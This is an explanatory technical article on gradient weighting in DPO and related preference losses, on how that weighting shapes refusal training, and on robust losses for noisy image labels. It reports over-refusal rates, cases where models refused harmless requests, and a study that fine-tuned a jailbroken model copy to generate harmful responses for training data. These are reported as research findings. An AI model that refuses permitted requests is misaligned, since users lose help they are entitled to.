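# Gradient weighting in preference losses and how models learn to refuse

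## How preference pairs train a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. It comes after pre-training, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then train the model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known method of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Kumar and Smith (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, call it a widely used approach to safety.

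Preference training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. Some preference pairs change the model's parameters a lot and others hardly at all, and how much each pair contributes changes during training. This uneven influence is called gradient weighting, and it directly affects whether a model learns to refuse.

### What a pair contains and where it comes from

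Suppose a user asks for a text message that impersonates a bank's fraud department to trick the user's grandmother into revealing her card PIN. A preference pair consists of this prompt and two responses. The chosen response is a short refusal, such as "I can't help with tricking her into giving up her PIN." The rejected response is a ready-to-send scam message of about 200 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes). *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes safety data the same way, with a chosen response that refuses and a rejected one that contains the harmful content. Such a pair is a clear refusal pair. Safety data also contains same-type pairs, in which both responses refuse or both comply and the label marks the better one.

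In the original DPO recipe, developers sample two responses from the model and ask people which is better. AI raters can replace the people, and an existing dataset can replace the sampling (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Unintentional Unalignment*). Some developers keep sampling during training. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small general-purpose models, the developers drew two responses at a time from the current model, had a reward model rank them, and weighted each response by its estimated probability of being preferred.

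A preference pair for a harmful request needs a refusal to prefer and a harmful response to reject, but a model that always complies or always refuses produces only one of the two. To get both, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. They took harmful responses from that jailbroken copy and safe ones from an aligned model, then checked the pairs by hand.

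The wording of a refusal also matters, because two refusals can mean the same thing and still train a model differently. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili compared refusals written by people with refusals the model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills, so the team kept the self-generated ones. This is one team's experience with a 1.9-billion-parameter model.

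### From log-probabilities to the DPO loss

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Because that product is usually tiny, researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. It is measured in nats and is never above zero. A 200-token response that averages −1 nat per token has a log-probability of −200 nats.

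DPO measures change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model. The margin of a pair is

m = β × { [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)] }

In words, the margin is β times how much more the log-probability of the chosen response has risen than that of the rejected one. It starts at zero, because the two models start out identical. The constant β is a positive number that the developer sets, 0.1 in Bilibili's case. The DPO loss for the pair is

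loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ turns any margin into a number between 0 and 1. The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to the reference model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(reward/β). Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the reward and got β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

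The derivation then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response is σ of the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, so the probability becomes σ(m). The loss is therefore an ordinary classification loss, and it is small when the model's probabilities imply the same preference as the label.

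### The gradient as a weight times a direction

The gradient of the loss tells the training algorithm how to change the parameters. It takes two steps to find. Differentiating −log σ(m) with respect to m gives −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). Differentiating m with respect to the parameters gives β times the difference between two gradients, one for each response; the reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out. Multiplying the two results gives

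gradient of loss = −β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

Training moves against the gradient, so the minus sign cancels. The bracket gives the update direction, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, and falls towards 0 as the margin m grows, which is called saturation. Other preference losses replace σ(−m) with a different function of the margin.

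Saturation serves a purpose in the design by shifting training away from pairs that the model already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could make the model's text degenerate. For refusal, the problem is how the method defines "already orders correctly".

### One pair in numbers

Suppose that, for the PIN request with β = 0.1, early training lowers the log-probability of the 200-token scam message by 0.2 nats per token and leaves that of the refusal unchanged. The message has lost 40 nats, so the margin is 0.1 × (0 + 40) = 4. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.018, even though the refusal is no more likely than before. The weight on the pair's gradient has also dropped, from 0.5 to 0.018, which is about one twenty-eighth of its original value.

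The model may also still write scams almost as well as before. A drop of 0.2 nats per token leaves each token with, on average, about 82% of its former probability. Over 200 tokens, this compounds to make that exact text vastly less probable, but a lightly reworded version of the same message may be as probable as ever.

| Change in the refusal (nats) | Change in the scam message (nats) | Margin | Gradient weight |
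|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −40 | 4 | 0.018 |
| −20 | −60 | 4 | 0.018 |
| +10 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability. If the refusal's log-probability falls by 20 nats and the scam message's by 60, the loss and the weight are the same as if the refusal had held steady and the scam message had fallen by 40, but the refusal is now far less probable than before training. Razin and colleagues note that reducing such a loss requires only a wider gap between the two responses, and researchers have repeatedly observed chosen responses losing probability during training. Zhao and colleagues object that, in safety training, DPO favours a large margin between safe and harmful responses over making safe ones more probable.

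The refusal's short length also limits how much its log-probability can rise. Suppose the refusal has 20 tokens and starts with a log-probability of −15. Because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, the refusal can gain at most 15 nats, which adds 1.5 to the margin at β = 0.1. The scam message's log-probability can fall without limit, so at least 2.5 of any margin of 4 on this pair must come from lowering it. At β = 0.5, a gap of only 8 nats would produce the same margin and the same small weight.

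The margin can be misleading even when the refusal becomes more likely, as happened in a real training run. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse. In one attempt, the pairs set a good refusal against the model's own harmful answer, with β = 0.1. After 153 training steps, the model ordered nearly all the training pairs correctly, with a margin of 1.03. But it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its freely generated answers did not change even on prompts from the training data.

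Saturation does not explain that result. A margin of 1.03 corresponds to a weight of about 0.26, roughly half the starting value, so the pairs were still contributing to the gradient when training stopped. The chosen responses accounted for 0.85 of the margin, which at β = 0.1 means that the refusals had gained about 8.5 nats and become several thousand times more probable. Menezes and colleagues point out that the training metric compares two fixed texts, whereas behaviour depends on the first token the model generates in its own response. If a model is likely enough to comply at the start, a refusal can become thousands of times more probable and still be rare. The test used only sixteen requests, but the team got a very different result from supervised fine-tuning that raised the probability of refusals directly. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests.

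### Where developers use preference losses for safety

Preference losses are still used for safety, often alongside other goals. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, the preference data for the reasoning models covers 200,000 prompts, about 11,900 of them from safety datasets. A large model wrote the chosen responses and a much smaller one wrote the rejected responses. Each pair therefore contrasts a more capable model with a less capable one, but not necessarily a refusal with compliance.

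DPO therefore had a modest effect on safety. On the developers' safety benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 64.8 after SFT and 65.3 after DPO. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without a long reasoning trace and had a somewhat different preference mix, fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Both models were trained on many skills at once, so these scores are weak evidence of what DPO could do with clear refusal pairs alone.

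In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) of ETH Zurich fine-tuned several open models on refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs sampled from the fine-tuned models. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. For the instruction-tuned version of Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, attack success on a multilingual test fell from 10.3% to 3.0% after fine-tuning and to 1.4% after DPO. Over-refusal on closely matched harmless prompts rose from 10.3% to 13.4% after fine-tuning, then fell to 6.3% after DPO.

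In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO barely changed attack success, which was 1.7% after SFT and 2.0% after DPO, but it cut over-refusal on the matched prompts from 14.1% to 5.3%. These two models learned to refuse mostly from SFT, and DPO mainly helped them separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. That benefit was uneven, since DPO raised the Apertus model's over-refusal on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, from 27.4% to 34.6%.

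Some developers have stopped treating a flat refusal as the ideal answer. OpenAI introduced training on "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal works badly for dual-use requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a request for the exact current, battery and wiring needed to ignite fireworks. An earlier model, o3, supplied the figures, whereas GPT-5 declined, explained why, and offered safety standards and a checklist for equipment suppliers.

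OpenAI trains this behaviour with a reward rather than the DPO loss. The reward penalises unsafe output according to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness. Preference pairs can be built with the same aim. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores several sampled responses for helpfulness and harm, chooses one that is both safe and informative, and rejects the most harmful one. Its rule deliberately avoids choosing terse refusals. A safe, informative response may share much of its subject matter and wording with the rejected one, unlike a one-line refusal.

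Whichever answer developers want, the weighting of preference pairs determines how much each pair contributes to an update. A dataset may mix clear refusal pairs, whose margins can grow quickly, with pairs whose responses barely differ or whose labels are wrong. When the scam message becomes less probable, other responses must become more probable, but the DPO loss, −log σ(m), does not require those responses to be refusals.

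## How a loss weights easy and hard examples under label noise

The DPO loss is cross-entropy applied to a choice between two responses, and researchers had studied how cross-entropy weights training examples for years before DPO existed. They worked mostly with image classifiers, because large image datasets contain wrong labels, known as label noise, and a neural network memorises them if it trains for long enough.

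An image classifier assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". If p is the probability it assigns to the labelled class, then cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is −log p. Most experiments on label noise use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Researchers replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, train a classifier, and measure its accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

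### Why cross-entropy learns wrong labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compared cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which for this kind of classifier amounts to 1 − p. The two gradients differ by a single factor:

gradient of cross-entropy = −(1/p) × gradient of p

gradient of mean absolute error = −gradient of p

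The factor 1/p is 100 for an image with p = 0.01 and about 1.1 for an image with p = 0.9, so cross-entropy gives more weight to images whose labels the model gives a low probability. These are the images the model still has to learn if the labels are clean. With noisy labels, however, many of them are images that the model has recognised correctly and an annotator has mislabelled, so cross-entropy strongly trains the model to reproduce the annotator's mistakes.

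The gradient of mean absolute error lacks cross-entropy's factor of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the labeled class. Zhang and Sabuncu concluded that mean absolute error "treats every sample equally", which makes it more robust to wrong labels but harder to train. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, cross-entropy reached 39.92% test accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while mean absolute error never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes. As a compromise, they proposed generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where the developer picks q between 0 and 1. It approaches cross-entropy as q falls to 0 and equals mean absolute error at q = 1.

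### One class margin, different weights

Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed that these losses share an update direction and differ only in how strongly they apply it. A classifier first computes a score s for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For the labelled class y, this can be rearranged as

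p = σ(Δ), where Δ = s_y − log(sum of e^s over all the other classes)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the DPO loss, and Δ is the class margin, which measures how far the labelled class's score is above the rest. An image is easy when its class margin is large and positive, and hard when the margin is strongly negative.

Because the slope of σ is p(1 − p), the chain rule gives, for any loss ℓ that depends only on p,

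gradient of loss = ℓ′(p) × p(1 − p) × gradient of Δ

The last factor, the update direction, raises the labelled class's score by one unit and lowers the other scores by one unit in total, so its overall size with respect to the scores is the same for every image. The weight is the product of the other factors, with the sign reversed. For cross-entropy, ℓ′(p) is −1/p, so the weight is 1 − p, the classification counterpart of DPO's σ(−m). For mean absolute error, ℓ′(p) is −1, so the weight is p(1 − p).

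The same calculation applies to generalized cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a multiple of mean absolute error to cross-entropy (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*). In the table, a is the share of mean absolute error in that mixture. The numerical columns use q = 0.7 and a = 0.7.

| Loss | Formula | Weight | Hard image (p = 0.01) | Uncertain image (p = 0.5) | Easy image (p = 0.99) |
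|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | (1 − p^q)/q | p^q(1 − p) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | −(1 − a) log p + a(1 − p) | (1 − a + ap)(1 − p) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

All four weights shrink on easy images, but on hard images they differ by a factor of up to 100. The weight for cross-entropy keeps rising as an image gets harder. The weight for mean absolute error is bell-shaped and peaks at p = 0.5. The weight for generalized cross-entropy is a lopsided bell that peaks at p = 0.41 when q = 0.7. Symmetric cross-entropy still gives hard images substantial weight because it includes ordinary cross-entropy.

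### The dispute over "equal" treatment

*IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) disputes the claim that mean absolute error treats every example equally. It measures each example's weight as the total size of its gradient with respect to the class scores, which for mean absolute error is 4p(1 − p). This is the same bell-shaped curve as in the table, apart from a constant, and it gives the most weight to examples about which the model is uncertain.

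Both calculations are correct. Zhang and Sabuncu looked at the number multiplying the gradient of p, which is the same for every image. But the gradient of p is tiny when p is near 0 or 1, because σ is almost flat there. Training changes the model by the whole gradient, so the bell-shaped description is a more accurate account of what each image contributes. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) still uses the older description, attributing the loss's robustness to uniform treatment of all samples.

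Researchers also disagree about why mean absolute error learns so poorly. Wang, Hua and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. With cross-entropy, it agreed with 96.2% of the correct training labels and 75.0% of the wrong ones. With mean absolute error, it agreed with only 8.1% of the wrong labels, but only 74.3% of the correct ones. They attributed the poor fit to weights that vary too little between examples for informative images to stand out. A new weight, e^(8p(1−p)), raised agreement with the correct labels to 93.1%, lowered agreement with the wrong ones to 6.5%, and raised test accuracy from 66.9% to 81.5%.

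The remedy works, but it does not support their explanation very well. Under mean absolute error, an image with p = 0.5 has about 25 times the weight of an image with p = 0.01. Under the new weight, the ratio is about 7 because the weight never drops below 1. The model learned more when the contrast between uncertain and hard images was smaller, which is easier to explain if the original problem was that hard images had almost no weight. Ou and Zhang also point out that mean absolute error fails on clean labels, where there are no wrong labels to tell apart from the right ones.

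### Two ways a robust loss can fail to learn

Ou and Zhang begin their own explanation with the number of classes. A new classifier has random scores, so it spreads its probability over all the classes, and p starts lower when there are more of them. They approximate the average initial class margin as −2.6 for 10 classes and −5.1 for 100. At those margins, the weight for mean absolute error is about 26% of its maximum with 10 classes but only 2.4% with 100. The weight for cross-entropy is close to its maximum in both cases.

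To test this, Ou and Zhang trained the same networks with different losses on clean labels. They scaled every weighting curve to the same peak so that no loss had an advantage merely from larger updates. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy reached 92.96% test accuracy and mean absolute error 91.93%, but on CIFAR-100 they reached 71.02% and 9.85%. With mean absolute error, accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images was barely higher than on the test images, at 10.32%, so the model had failed to learn even the training data. Its average weight over the run was about 300 times smaller than with cross-entropy, and most class margins had hardly moved by the time the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had decayed to zero.

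Weights can also start large and shrink too fast. Normalized cross-entropy divides the ordinary cross-entropy for the labelled class by the sum of the cross-entropies for all classes. Its weight, like that of cross-entropy, is highest at the start of training, but it drops much faster as the class margin improves. An extra term in its gradient makes the drop even steeper by pushing the model towards confident predictions. On clean CIFAR-100, this loss reached only 29.67% accuracy. Adding mean absolute error raised accuracy to 68.28%, far above what either loss achieved alone, because the weight of mean absolute error grows as that of normalized cross-entropy shrinks.

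If tiny initial weights are the problem, moving the bell-shaped weight curve should solve it. Ou and Zhang tested two changes, shifting the curve sideways and stretching it, so that the average image would get substantial weight at the start of training. In a separate set of runs on clean CIFAR-100, plain mean absolute error reached 3.69% accuracy, the shifted version 68.57%, and the stretched version 70.97%, level with cross-entropy. The stretched version probably did better because its weight declines more slowly as class margins grow, which leaves more time to learn from correctly labelled images. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, the stretched version reached 60.57%, against 39.92% for cross-entropy in earlier published results.

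Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, reached the same diagnosis using a different method. They kept the loss unchanged and added a constant to the labelled class's score during training, which moves untrained images towards the middle of the bell. On clean CIFAR-100, a constant of 3 raised accuracy with mean absolute error from 6.84% to 76.49%, slightly above cross-entropy's 75.88%. The problem gets worse with scale. On WebVision, a set of more than a million web images in 1,000 classes, generalized cross-entropy reached only 13.28% with its usual q, but 64.85% after they recalculated q for the larger number of classes, compared with 62.55% for cross-entropy.

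The drawback of these repairs is that any change that gives hard images more weight also gives mislabelled images more weight. With 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, mean absolute error with the constant of 3 reached 44.20% accuracy, below cross-entropy's 46.46%. With a constant of 1.5, it reached 55.71%.

In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the poor fit of generalized cross-entropy to its not being convex in the class scores, which means it has flat or downward-curving regions that can stall training. Their convex version learned faster on CIFAR-100 and clearly beat the original on a 50-class part of WebVision. When they tuned each loss separately, though, the convex version led on CIFAR-100 by only 52.65% to 51.37% with 40% noise, and had no advantage with clean labels. The convex version also changes how much weight examples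 get at the start of training. By their gradient formula, an untrained model with 100 classes pushes the labelled class's score up at about 99% of full strength. Their results therefore fit Ou and Zhang's explanation as well as their own.

### How the weight separates clean labels from wrong ones

A loss cannot directly distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, but a bell-shaped weight helps because networks learn correctly labelled images sooner than mislabelled ones. Images of cats labelled "cat" share features and push the model in similar directions, whereas mislabelled images push it in scattered directions.

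Most images start on the left-hand slope of the bell, where a larger class margin brings a larger weight. The margins of correctly labelled images rise first, which increases their weights and makes their margins rise faster. As the model gets better at recognising cats, it becomes less likely to answer "truck" for a cat labelled "truck", so that image's class margin falls and its weight shrinks towards zero. Cross-entropy counteracts this because it gives an image more weight as its class margin falls.

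Ou and Zhang measured the effect by dividing the average weight of correctly labelled images by the average weight of mislabelled ones. The table gives this ratio for CIFAR-10, along with the accuracy lost relative to training on clean labels. In uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. In patterned noise, each affected class is typically mislabelled as a particular other class. The human noise comes from real annotators, who got about 40% of the labels wrong. Asymmetric generalized cross-entropy is a later robust loss whose weight is also bell-shaped.

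| Loss | Uniform noise (lightest level): ratio | Points lost | Patterned noise: ratio | Points lost | Human noise: ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.39 | 15.5 | 0.32 | 7.1 | 0.53 | 28.5 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.96 | 6.8 | 0.36 | 7.4 | 0.72 | 21.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 1.32 | 10.4 |
| Asymmetric generalized cross-entropy | 3.02 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 9.4 | 1.28 | 21.7 |

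Under light uniform noise, the average mislabelled image had about two and a half times the weight of a correctly labelled one with cross-entropy, and less than a third of the weight with mean absolute error. Losses with higher ratios generally lost less accuracy, but the relationship is weak. Under human noise, asymmetric generalized cross-entropy had almost the same ratio as mean absolute error but lost twice as much accuracy. The ratio also partly reflects what the model has learned, since each weight depends on the current class margin.

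Patterned mistakes are harder to filter out than random ones. If annotators regularly label cats as dogs, the mislabelled cats share features, and the model can learn the mistake as a rule. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compared many losses on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of noise. With 40% uniform noise, generalized cross-entropy, a robust loss, reached 82.31% and cross-entropy reached 58.07%. With 40% patterned noise, generalized cross-entropy lost this advantage, reaching 72.77% against 73.56% for cross-entropy.

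Reducing the weight of hard examples also risks neglecting images that are hard but correctly labelled. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that even models trained with cross-entropy under-learn such images when labels are noisy. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy under cross-entropy was above 90% on the easiest class and about 60% on the hardest. With symmetric cross-entropy, it ranged from 75% to 95% across classes. The researchers argued that failing to learn the hard classes reduced overall accuracy more than memorising wrong labels did.

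### Why long training undoes the protection

A bell-shaped weight delays the learning of wrong labels but may not prevent it. Once the model has learned the correctly labelled images well, they move down the right-hand side of the bell and their weights shrink too. The mislabelled images still have small weights, but together they can then dominate the update.

A loss's apparent robustness to wrong labels depends partly on when training stops. Ou and Zhang demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate and enough extra training, a classifier using mean absolute error fitted the wrong labels, as one using cross-entropy did. They could also make cross-entropy look robust by raising or lowering its learning rate. A higher rate adds random variation that discourages memorisation, and with a lower rate, training ends before the model has finished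 learning the correctly labelled images.

In 2026, Hu and Ma confirmed the problem on harder data. They trained on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noise with two robust losses, generalized cross-entropy and a combination of normalized cross-entropy with another bell-weighted loss. Performance with both improved quickly at first, then levelled off or got worse under several noise conditions.

One response is to remove suspect examples from the update. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed this in 2018 with a truncated loss that is constant, and so has zero gradient, whenever p is below a threshold such as 0.5. An untrained model would put nearly every image below that threshold, so in practice they removed images at intervals during training. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) goes further, with losses whose gradient is zero or reversed for images that are probably mislabelled. A reversed gradient moves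 the model away from the given label, which helps if the label is wrong but does damage if the image is merely difficult.

### Two routes to robustness

The theory behind these losses rests on a condition called symmetry. A loss is symmetric if, for any set of scores, adding up its values over every possible label gives the same constant. Suppose that, with probability r, an annotator picks a label at random from C classes. The average loss on the noisy data is then

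noisy loss = (1 − r) × clean loss + (r/C) × average of the loss summed over all labels

If the loss summed over all classes is constant, label noise only scales down the clean loss and adds a fixed amount. The same model therefore minimises both the clean and noisy losses at any noise rate short of completely random labels. Mean absolute error meets this condition because the values of 1 − p over all C classes always add up to C − 1, but cross-entropy does not. The result applies to the best possible model given unlimited data, not to how a real training run proceeds, so mean absolute error can meet the condition and still learn almost nothing on CIFAR-100 or memorise wrong digits on MNIST.

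Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, point out that there are two very different ways to satisfy this condition. Mean absolute error does it by shrinking the gradient on examples that the model gets wrong, since their labels may be wrong. The unhinged loss does it by continuing to push on examples that the model already gets right, since their labels are probably correct. Its formula is

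unhinged loss = −(score of the labelled class) + (average score of all classes)

The unhinged loss is a linear function of the scores, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every image, easy or hard, throughout training. Because the loss never saturates, correctly labelled images never drop out of the update, and they can keep outweighing the mislabelled ones as long as they are in the majority. With more than two classes, the loss does not fit Ou and Zhang's factoring exactly, because it pushes down all the other classes equally rather than in proportion to their probabilities.

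Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, apart from constants, the unhinged loss is the only useful convex loss that is symmetric and treats all classes alike. They also showed that subtracting any loss's average over all labels makes it symmetric, and that doing this to cross-entropy gives the unhinged loss. The unhinged loss can fall without limit as the scores grow, so they had to normalise the scores to keep training stable.

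Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared each approach with a mixture of the two, which they call α-MAE. Their CIFAR-100 results follow, with uniform noise in the middle column and real mistakes by human annotators in the last. They did not report results for cross-entropy or mean absolute error on the human labels.

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% uniform noise | Human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.25% | 47.75% | – |
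| Mean absolute error | 16.74% | 7.29% | – |
| Unhinged | 74.65% | 59.90% | 54.33% |
| α-MAE | 73.96% | 65.90% | 59.41% |

The unhinged loss learned the 100 classes nearly as well as cross-entropy and was much more robust to label noise, without reducing the weight of hard examples at all. The mixture did even better on noisy labels. It multiplies mean absolute error by the number of classes so that both parts of the mixture have equally large gradients on an untrained model. This avoids the tiny initial example weights that severely impair learning with mean absolute error alone.

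The learning-rate schedule mattered even more in one of their tests. With 40% patterned noise and a learning rate that declined smoothly to zero, the unhinged loss scored 42.56% on CIFAR-100 and cross-entropy scored 45.49%. When they held the rate constant until the last 5% of training and then cut it, the unhinged loss scored 64.84% and cross-entropy scored 49.08%.

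## The weighting curves of DPO and related losses

The DPO loss is −log p, where p = σ(m) is the probability that the model assigns to the labelled preference. This is binary cross-entropy on the margin m, so the weights from image classification also apply, with m in place of the class margin Δ. For example, mean absolute error becomes the preference loss σ(−m), which has the bell-shaped weight σ(m) × σ(−m).

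### A common formula

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several preference losses have the form f(m) and differ only in the function f. By the chain rule,

gradient of loss = f′(m) × gradient of m

The weight is therefore −f′(m), the steepness of the loss curve at the pair's current margin. Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at m = 0, so that the first update raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

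DPO uses the logistic loss for f. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses squared error, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Tang and colleagues also listed classification losses that nobody had yet turned into a preference method, including the exponential and Savage losses. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a method from symmetric losses in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Symmetric losses include the mean-absolute-error version, which they call the sigmoid loss, and the unhinged loss.

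| Loss | f(m) | Weight | m = −4 | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | σ(−m) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mean absolute error | σ(−m) | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 2(1 − m) | 10 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 54.6 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
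| Savage | σ(−m)² | 2σ(m)σ(−m)² | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Unhinged | −m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the learning rate can offset the overall size of the weights in a row, so each weight should be compared with the value at m = 0 in the same row. DPO's weight is 0.5 at m = 0 and never exceeds 1, so a pair with a very negative margin counts at most twice as much as a pair at m = 0. Under the exponential loss, a pair at m = −4 counts about 55 times as much as a pair at m = 0.

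The weights for mean absolute error and the Savage loss shrink both for easy pairs, which the model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and for hard pairs, which it ranks incorrectly by a wide margin. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the weight on hard pairs more gently to make DPO less sensitive to wrong labels.

SLiC's weight is a step function. A pair has full weight while its margin is below the target, here 1, and zero weight otherwise.

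IPO's weight falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the target and turning negative beyond it, which reverses the update. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that Azar and colleagues designed IPO partly because DPO can drift too far from the reference model and settle on a single response. Tang and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, the first of which always beats the other two. DPO keeps pushing the first response's probability towards 1 with ever smaller updates, whereas IPO and SLiC stop at their targets.

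IPO's original formula gives the target as 1/(2τ) nats, where τ is a constant that the developer sets. This equals 1/β in the table's notation, so at β = 0.1 the target is a gap of 10 nats between the two responses' changes in log-probability. If the 200-token scam message from the PIN example supplies the whole gap, it has to lose only 0.05 nats per token, which leaves each token with about 95% of its former probability. If the message has already lost 40 nats, the margin is 4 and the weight is −6, three times its starting size. Because the weight is negative, IPO would then make the scam message more probable and the refusal less probable.

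### Losses with a different margin

Three other well-known losses measure the margin differently, and they can also weight the chosen and rejected responses unequally. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, cover all of them by giving each response its own weight:

update = (chosen weight) × gradient of log π(chosen) − (rejected weight) × gradient of log π(rejected)

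The two weights are equal for DPO and IPO. The table gives the weights for simple preference optimization (SimPO), contrastive preference optimization (CPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and the original version of SLiC, which has no reference model.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen weight | Rejected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | s = β × (chosen response's average log-probability per token − rejected response's average) | βσ(γ − s) ÷ chosen length | βσ(γ − s) ÷ rejected length |
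| CPO | c = β × [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] | βσ(−c) + λ | βσ(−c) |
| Original SLiC | h = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) | 1 + λ if h < δ, otherwise λ | 1 if h < δ, otherwise 0 |
| KTO | chosen: u = β × [log π − log π_ref − z]; rejected: the same with the sign reversed | βσ(u)σ(−u) | βσ(u)σ(−u), with its own u |

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the total log-probability with the average per token, partly because a longer text usually has a lower total. They also added a target margin, γ, to the DPO formula:

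SimPO loss = −log σ(s − γ)

The target shifts DPO's weighting curve to the right. With γ = 1, a pair at s = 0 has a σ term of 0.73 instead of 0.50, and a pair at s = 4 has 0.05 instead of 0.02. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. These values of β are larger than DPO's usual 0.1 because they multiply an average per token instead of a total over hundreds of tokens.

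CPO's loss is −log σ(c) − λ log π(chosen). The first term has the same weighting curve as DPO but uses no reference model. The second is an SFT term, a cross-entropy loss that raises the probability of the chosen response. It adds a constant λ to the chosen weight, so CPO keeps training on the chosen response after the rejected weight has fallen to nearly zero. The original SLiC loss has the same kind of term.

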